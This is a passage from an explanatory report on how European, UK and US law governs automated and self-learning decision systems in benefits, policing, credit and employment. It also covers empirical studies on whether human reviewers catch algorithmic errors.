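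Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any unit uses machine learning to set its criteria. Kuşkonmaz reports that member states are sceptical about sharing their risk assessments, for administrative and national security reasons. Descriptions of the technology also vary. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* refers to "dynamic" algorithms or pre-established behavioural models, while Kuşkonmaz describes a system of coded rules.

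The court interpreted two words in one directive, which a housing-benefit authority does not apply. Thönnes and Vavoula nevertheless argue that the judgment provides standards for other security systems, such as ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa. The argument about effective remedies could apply more widely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a remedy whenever an authority applies EU law.

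### Germany: police data analysis

Eight months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the air passenger judgment when it ruled on statutes that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg link and analyse stored data. Under the court's sliding scale, the police need stronger grounds for methods that intrude more deeply into people's lives. A simple search for a known name is at the lower end, while software that searches for unknown patterns or assesses the danger a particular person poses is at the upper end.

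The court held that self-learning systems, by which it meant AI in general, can be particularly intrusive. They refine the profiles that police officers use or create new ones, and then combine these in further stages of analysis. As they learn, they can move further and further from their original human programming, until the state may be unable to oversee them. The court also mentioned the risk of discrimination, and the danger that outsiders could manipulate data unnoticed if private companies or foreign states supplied the software.

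Of these concerns, only the growing detachment from human programming clearly depends on learning, and it could arise during training as well as in use. The others also apply to frozen models, and some apply to software without any machine learning. The court recognised that even rigidly programmed software can be too complex for police officers or the people affected to scrutinise, and it required legal safeguards for such software too if the method is intrusive.

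A statute may allow the police to carry out intrusive analysis if there is an "identifiable danger" to life, liberty or another particularly weighty interest. A danger is identifiable if the police can tell from specific facts what kind of incident might happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved. In such cases, the police may use self-learning systems, but only with special procedural safeguards. A statute that allows precautionary analysis without such a danger must explicitly rule these systems out.

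To meet this requirement, the legislature must itself limit how far the analysis is automated; it is not enough for the police to choose modest settings for their software. The legislature may leave technical details to the authorities if they document and publish them. The court also wanted written reasons for each precautionary analysis, and suggested that data protection officers could make random checks. For complex software, the law might also have to provide for state monitoring of performance over time. The court left the details of such safeguards open because they were not part of the case, so a police force that wanted to use a self-learning system against an identifiable danger would need safeguards but could not learn from the ruling which ones.

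The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. In May 2023 the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) published a resolution, *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), whose title calls on the police and the intelligence services to observe the constitutional requirements for automated data analysis. Hesse rewrote its provision that year, and Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg have since authorised their police to analyse data. Any such statute that permits precautionary analysis without an identifiable danger must contain the exclusion.

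The German rule does not transfer easily to benefits. The court was concerned that people seldom learn that the police have analysed their data, so courts have few chances to correct how the police use their powers. But a household refused housing benefit receives a letter and can appeal. On the other hand, the police analysis produces a lead for officers to pursue, whereas the housing-benefit system denies people money with no further check.

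### Finland: rules that the authority writes

After Finland's Constitutional Committee criticised the 2019 bill, the government prepared general legislation on automated decisions, which came into force in May 2023. Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act now allows an authority to decide a case automatically if no issues in it need individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the issues that do. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance, based on the applicable law.

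A model that learns from past cases gets its rules from the data, so section 53e does not allow it to take decisions, even if it is frozen. The government intended to exclude learning systems when it proposed the law. Having an official approve each version would probably not make the model lawful, because the authority must derive its processing rules from the law, and approval would not turn learned weights into legal conditions.

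Finnish authorities can still change their processing rules. Related amendments to the law on public information management require them to document an automated process, control its quality and formally decide to put it into use. People can also ask for a free reconsideration of an automated decision, and an official must carry out that review.

This approach avoids the French uncertainty about validation but excludes learned models that people could test and understand. For housing benefit, this is probably a small loss, because conditions such as the income limit are already written down. The authority could use ordinary software to grant clear applications and send doubtful ones to an official. It could perhaps use a learned model to sort applications or help officials find relevant documents, since section 53e concerns how an authority decides a case. But a model that determined which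 applicants faced close scrutiny could still cause harm like that in the Dutch childcare scandal.

### Germany and Sweden: statutes that do not mention learning

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The law must therefore prescribe a single correct result once the facts are known.

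The facts can be uncertain even when the law prescribes the result. For example, a benefit may depend on whether two tenants live together as a couple. The authority has no discretion over the answer, but a model could estimate the likelihood from their addresses and bank records. Section 35a does not specify whether a legal provision could permit such estimates, or whether the model could update itself. The authority must still apply the legal conditions correctly, so a high score from the model cannot replace a finding that the tenants are a couple.

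Separate codes govern taxes and social benefits. For social benefits, including housing benefit, an authority may fully automate a decision without specific permission, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. It must also consider any relevant facts the applicant provides that the automated procedure would otherwise miss.

German tax offices can issue fully automated assessments and use risk-management systems to select returns for closer examination. Under the tax code, officials must also examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, and the tax offices must regularly check whether the system achieves its purpose. The random selection would help reveal a feedback loop. The tax administration must not publish details of the system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. In France, an authority that cannot disclose how an algorithm works must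 not use it as the sole basis for a decision.

Sweden's rule is the most open. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lets one official make a decision alone, several officials make it together, or the authority make it automatically. It does not require a separate legal provision for each type of decision or require the authority to write the rules in advance, and it does not exclude cases that involve discretion.

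Swedish law has no special rule against self-learning systems, but general administrative law still limits what an authority can do. It must have a legal basis for its actions and treat people objectively. If a decision significantly affects someone, the authority must usually state which provisions it applied and which circumstances were decisive. An authority would have difficulty meeting this requirement if it based a refusal on the housing-benefit score. It could do so more easily if it used a self-learning system only to extract figures from documents.

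| Rule | What it forbids | What it permits | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Article 47 and decision 2018-765 DC | Administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the controller's control and validation | Decisions based solely on an algorithm whose rules the controller defined in advance, if the three conditions are met | Whether the controller must validate each change, each version, a range of rules or only the learning method |
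| EU: air passenger screening | Systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review | Criteria that people set, review and update, with an official checking every match | Whether a unit may use a learned model that people understand and approve |
| Germany: police data analysis | Self-learning systems, in the broad sense of AI, when the police analyse data before any identifiable danger | Self-learning systems with special safeguards, if there is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest | Which safeguards are sufficient |
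| Finland: section 53e | Automated decisions based on rules that a model has learned from data | Automated decisions based on rules that the authority has drawn up from the law | How far a learned model may sort or prepare cases |
| Germany: section 35a | Full automation without a legal provision, or where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment | Full automation of other decisions | Whether the software may learn, during training or in use |
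| Sweden: section 28 | Nothing specific to learning systems | Automated decisions in general, subject to duties such as giving reasons | When a self-learning system can satisfy those duties |

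## When must a person take part in a decision, and what counts as taking part?

The French, Finnish, Swedish and German statutes on automated decisions govern public authorities. A bank that refuses a loan, or a platform that blocks a driver's account, must instead comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which also binds public authorities across the EU. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether a person took part in the decision, and it treats self-learning systems and simple fixed rules alike.

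### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise describes a general ban with listed exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful in three situations:

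- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must set out the safeguards, which is partly why national rules differ so much.

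The housing-benefit authority would need such a law, because it has no contract with its applicants and people who cannot pay their rent can hardly refuse consent freely. A bank could rely on the contract exception, but only if automation is necessary. A bank that receives 50,000 applications a week has a better case than one that receives 50, because a few employees could read 50 applications.

A person can therefore take part at two points. If an official genuinely decides each case before the letter goes out, the decision is not solely automated and the ban does not apply. If the system decides alone under one of the exceptions, a person may take part only afterwards, when somebody asks. If only a fifth of the households wrongly refused by the housing-benefit authority asked for human intervention, as in the earlier appeals example, even a perfect reviewer would leave most of the mistakes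 uncorrected.

### When a score is already the decision

The case of SCHUFA, the German credit agency mentioned earlier, showed that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it gave her only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret.

In December 2023 the CJEU held in case C-634/21 that Article 22 of the GDPR covers a credit score if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU did not say how strong the influence has to be. Article 22 probably applies if a bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it might not if the bank refuses 60. The refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of the score's influence, since a bank employee may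 independently refuse an applicant because of the same unpaid debts that lowered the score.

The test can be awkward to apply to systems that select cases for examination, such as the Dutch childcare model. The officials who examined the files did not see the scores, so the scores could not directly sway their findings. But the model determined whose applications they examined, and the office withheld payments during the examination, sometimes for months. A family could argue that this delay was itself an automated decision with a significant effect, even though an official later decided the application.

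### What the person must be told

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know roughly how it was made. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

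Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores.

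The kind of explanation the court suggested can mislead if the system keeps learning. In the earlier example, an update raised an applicant's score to 0.63, above the cut-off of 0.60. The authority could truthfully tell her that she would have scored 0.40 without an irregular income and 0.51 without her recent move, so either change would have led to approval. Because this explanation considers only changes to her own data, it would not tell her that the previous week's version of the system would have approved her with the same data.

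The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for solely automated decisions. If an official signs a refusal, the applicant may therefore be entitled to less information about the score than if the software alone had refused the application. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It entitles affected people to an explanation of the system's role when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the decision.

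### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. As of early December 2026, its proposed change to Article 22 has not taken effect. PPC Land reports that the proposal would turn the individual right in Article 22 into a set of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions. It would also specify that a controller may decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the decision. The bank with 50 applications a week would then find it much easier to rely on the contract exception.

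The member states' first compromise text deleted the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' final negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the position's main changes to the GDPR, which concern sensitive data and AI training, and lists none to Article 22.

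The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. A joint committee draft from June largely keeps safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament should agree its position in February, after which the institutions can negotiate a final text. A separate omnibus amending the AI Act has already become law.

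### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is Uber's €824,990,000 fine. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed it in August 2026 because Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and had told drivers too little about it. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch regulator took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

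Uber's software monitored drivers for signs of fraud and low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Suspected fraud or low ratings led to temporary deactivation, and ratings that stayed low led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

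The regulator's reasoning on human review is short because it found no review to assess. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The decision gives little guidance on whether an employee who spends thirty seconds on each case counts as taking part.

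Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also points to its policies, which include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. A short suspension may do less harm, but a driver who lives on each week's fares can be significantly affected within days. Human review after a suspension is a safeguard, but it does not mean that a person took part in the original decision.

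Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the number covers only one of several years and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on turnover. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, while the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

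An earlier Dutch case dealt more directly with how much review is enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the team's role was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications its members had or that they had spoken to the drivers. So a company that relies on human review may have to prove what its reviewers did.

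### The AI Act: a person who can intervene

The AI Act addresses human involvement through the design of the system. It places duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, score creditworthiness or manage workers. The housing-benefit system would be high-risk.

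Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the provision as amended up to July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, choose not to use the system, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

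Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check every decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, its overseer is "on the loop", whereas lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person "in the loop". The housing-benefit authority could comply with Article 14 by having an official monitor the system and stop it if something went wrong. But it would still violate Article 22 if the system refused people on its own and no law authorised this.

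The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks catch more errors than a second reviewer who copies the first. If each reviewer misses one false match in five, the pair will miss one in 25 when their mistakes are independent, but one in five when the second copies the first. EU or national law may lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the cases the rule was meant for.

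Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the earlier housing-benefit example, a court heard the case 26 weeks after the refusal, so an authority that kept the logs only for the minimum period might delete them at about the time the judges asked for them.

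None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits, credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The member states gave final approval to the delay in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Until the new duties start, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in benefit decisions.

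### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An organisation assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. Other significant decisions may now be fully automated without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, if the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data and follows Article 22C.

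Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required organisations to inform people about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. Such regulations could settle cases that EU law leaves uncertain, but they could also set a low threshold for meaningful involvement.

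*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the outcome. An applicant whose case an official reviews in a mediocre but still "meaningful" way could thus have fewer specific rights than one whom the software refused by itself, even though the official's involvement is meant to protect her. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) describes the law on AI more broadly as patchy, with gaps that will leave some people without redress, and calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

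Huq turns to an older case, *Tameside* (1976), for protection. A local council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could select them without the teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

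Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on a machine's recommendation must inquire into the machine as well as the case. For example, an official who signs a refusal of housing benefit because the score is 0.63 needs some basis for believing that such scores are reliable and that the system is suited to housing benefit decisions. The applicant's income and tenancy agreement would not provide that basis.

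Courts usually let the authority decide how much to inquire. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. The cases Huq builds on did not involve AI, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to it. Huq's argument is strongest where an authority has never tested the system, and weaker where it has an outdated test report.

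### California: looking beyond the output

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which concerns automated decision systems in employment. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025.

SB 7 was unusually specific about what a reviewer has to do. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine that output and gather and review any other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. Under a rule like this, looking again at a driver's low average rating would not have been enough. The reviewer might also have had to find out whether a few hostile passengers were responsible for it.

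### Tests of meaningful involvement

No court or legislature has completely defined what counts as taking part, but the rules overlap enough to yield five tests. The test with the firmest basis is whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require both and reject token gestures. In a 2025 draft described by PPC Land, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens added that reviewers must use this authority when a case calls for it. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, but not to follow it, has only nominal authority.

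The reviewer also needs information. The EU guidelines require them to consider all the relevant data, and Article 14 requires that they be able to interpret the output. The information they need depends on their task. To decide whether a household is eligible, they need its income, rent and documents. To judge whether the score deserves any weight, they need to know how the system produced it and how often similar scores are wrong.

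The legal texts cover time in less detail. Article 26 refers only to "necessary support", although an otherwise qualified reviewer can do little in thirty seconds. The housing-benefit authority refuses about 385 applications a week. Reviewing them all would take two officials about 64 hours in total at ten minutes each, or ten or eleven officials 385 hours at an hour each. If the authority employs only two people for this task, it in effect limits reviews to an average of about ten minutes, even if its manual calls for more thorough ones.

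Finally, the person must have a real chance of changing the result. This is the practical meaning of *SCHUFA*, because a score that determines the outcome in almost every case leaves the person with little to decide. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that officials aren't reviewing the decisions, since 95% of the authority's refusals are right and a perfect reviewer would confirm them. But if ten officials share the work, each will see about 2,000 refusals a year, of which about 100 are wrong. An official who confirms all 2,000 is almost certainly not reviewing them. One who overturns 100 may be overturning correct refusals, so somebody has to check which decisions the official changed as well as how many.

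### When the system has changed since the reviewer's training

These tests describe a reviewer at one moment. In a self-learning system, the rules behind the recommendation may change every week while the reviewer's training, instructions and habits stay the same.

Frequent updates most directly affect the officials' competence. Suppose officials learned in January that the model often misjudges students but is reliable for self-employed people. By June, after some 20 updates, the reverse may be true. The officials will still check students' files closely and self-employed people's files quickly, and their training will have made them more confident in doing so. A certificate from January would show that they had been trained, but Article 14 requires that they can understand the system's capacities and limitations, which would have changed by June. A short weekly briefing would help only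 if somebody had tested the new version and had something to report. A one-hour briefing for ten officials would also take ten working hours a week away from reviewing files.

Information is easier to keep current. If the authority stores every version of the system, which a court might also need, it can show the official an explanation based on the version that scored the application. The official would also benefit from knowing whether the previous version would have given a different answer, since a case whose result changed after an update is an obvious candidate for closer review. Article 14 does not specifically require the screen to show this.

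Under *Tameside*, a change in the system could make an old inquiry inadequate. An authority that tested its model thoroughly when it bought it would have reasonable grounds to rely on the scores at first. After 30 updates, it would be using a different model from the one it tested. Whether a court would then find its reliance irrational might depend on how far the updates could have changed the results and whether the authority had any warning. Its reliance would be much harder to defend if it knew that successful appeals had risen sharply.

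An official who can overturn the system's decisions keeps that authority after an update, but has no authority over the update itself. The official can reverse a refusal and then see the next version make the same mistake. Reviews can even make the system worse, because if an official confirms a wrongful refusal, the next update will treat it as a correct decision. Article 14 also requires the power to stop the system, but this could mean stopping its decisions or stopping its learning. A button that stops the refusals may leave the model learning in the background, and one that stops the learning may leave the latest faulty version issuing refusals.

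A reviewer who can decide without the score is much less exposed to these changes. An official who compares a household's income and rent with the statutory conditions for housing benefit should reach the same answer whichever version flagged the application. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgement independently of a machine and people who form it through the machine's own representations, and note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. The law gives the housing official an independent basis for the decision, but a bank employee reviewing a loan application has less of one, because nobody can yet look up whether the applicant will repay. The employee can correct a wrong salary or a debt that belongs to somebody else, but may have little to compare with the model's risk estimate except their own experience with earlier versions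 of the model.

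## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

An official may have the authority, information and time to overturn a wrongful refusal and still confirm it. Researchers test how often this happens by giving people advice from a computer, some of it deliberately wrong or biased, and comparing their decisions with those of people who had no advice. Many of the results are discouraging, but reviewers did well in a few studies, usually when they had information that the machine lacked.

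### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, or if the person they lent to had repaid more.

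One group of 460 professionals chose without help. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without an AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

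The professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But the professionals ignored discriminatory advice no more often than other advice, so their independence offered little protection. Even a weak influence can change who gets hired if it pushes every choice in the same direction.

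They also had a reason to follow the AI, since most would have earned more by always doing so. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified, so the files gave participants little reason to prefer one of them over another, and the AI's recommendations may have influenced them more than they would in ordinary hiring.

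### Wrong advice about benefit rules

Benefits officials have a different task, because the law usually supplies a right answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The questions were deliberately hard, and the 31 caseworkers without advice got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance to vary their accuracy from 53% to 100%.

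The suggestions raised average accuracy to 70%, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without advice, 73% with a correct suggestion, and 18.5% with a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% without advice to about 30% with wrong advice. Apparently, more than half of the caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own changed their answer because of the chatbot's wrong suggestion.

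These figures imply that the more a reviewer already knows, the more accurate the machine must be to improve their answers rather than worsen them. Across the 35 questions, a chatbot's advice would raise the caseworkers' average accuracy if more than about 36% of it were correct, because they knew so little to begin with. On the easy questions, more than about 81% would have to be correct.

The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They also agreed with it about equally often whatever its quality. These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who could consult the handbook might do better, although many would be in a hurry.

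The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices create the same imbalance in effort by letting officials confirm a refusal with one click but requiring a written justification to overturn it.

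### Does the reviewer improve on the machine?

Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% of the answers right, which was 27 percentage points better than caseworkers without a chatbot but about 20 points worse than the chatbot alone. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they kept rejecting correct suggestions.

Someone deciding whether an official should check a machine's work should compare how the machine performs with and without the official. The evidence of a benefit is weaker here than when officials with a chatbot are compared with officials without one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them worsened performance when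 the AI was better than the people and improved it when the people were better.

AI is now better than people at some legal tasks. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment in which judges had decided a case with a legally correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached that answer every time, while the judges had done so 52% of the time. Judges did not review the model's answers, and the experiment covered one narrow kind of legal question. But if judges had replaced the model's answers with their own, the results would probably have been much worse.

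The housing-benefit authority faces this problem in a milder form. Of its 385 refusals a week, about 19 are wrong and 366 are right. Suppose officials catch 80% of the wrong refusals but also overturn 10% of the right ones. They will grant the benefit to about 15 eligible households and 37 ineligible ones, so the number of mistakes will rise from 19 to about 41. The authority could not claim that the officials had made its decisions more accurate, but it might still prefer this result, because losing a home is worse than receiving money in error and having to repay it.

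### Risk scores in court

Much of the early evidence concerns courts. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone, and could not judge how accurate the score was. Seeing the score also led them to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

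The participants were not judges, but studies of judges have found similar problems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises several. Researchers found that pretrial risk scores reduced the number of people in jail much less than reformers had expected, or not at all, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the scores. One study found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black, which widened the racial gap in detention.

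Another study used clerical errors that made some of Maryland's sentencing recommendations too harsh and others too lenient. Judges were a reasonable safeguard against the mistakenly harsh recommendations, which they tended to discount, but a poor one against the mistakenly lenient ones, which they were more likely to follow for violent offences.

In 2022, Green reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide that oversight. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can adopt a faulty system, point to the official who signs the decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

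*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) shows how a reviewer could miss a mistake by Avola, a non-self-learning tool that Dutch caseworkers use to assess benefit claims. The public algorithm register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but the tool's impact assessment does not report error rates. In one hypothetical scenario from the paper, a lookup in a government database fails. The caseworker trusts Avola because it seems merely to apply the law, so they miss the error and deny an eligible person the benefit. Caseworkers may catch most errors, but without error rates neither the public nor the agency can know.

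Green's criticism is therefore strongest against authorities that treat having a reviewer as proof that a system is safe. It is weaker as a general claim that people cannot correct algorithms, because some people have corrected them.

### Reviewers who caught mistakes

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If it predicts a very high risk that a child will end up in foster care, a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

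Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault was making database queries return zeros for parts of a family's history, so the software sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

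Most of the errors were small, and workers did not necessarily catch all of them. But unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they relied on the machine less when it was less reliable.

They had several advantages. The caller told them what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account. They could also look up the family's records, and according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), this let them use the correct history when the software had miscalculated it. A score based on a blank history would look odd to someone reading about three earlier investigations. The county had also told them to treat the score as one factor among several. By contrast, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI only information the professionals could also see, so the professionals had no facts of their own to check it against.

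A randomised trial of a similar tool had similar results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted the risk of foster care. Children were admitted to hospital for injuries 21% less often when the teams had access to the score, although the total number of investigations did not change.

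The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's past, they could concentrate on recent changes. The trial shows that the score helped the workers, but it is less certain that they made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills could only simulate that comparison. In their simulations, the teams did better.

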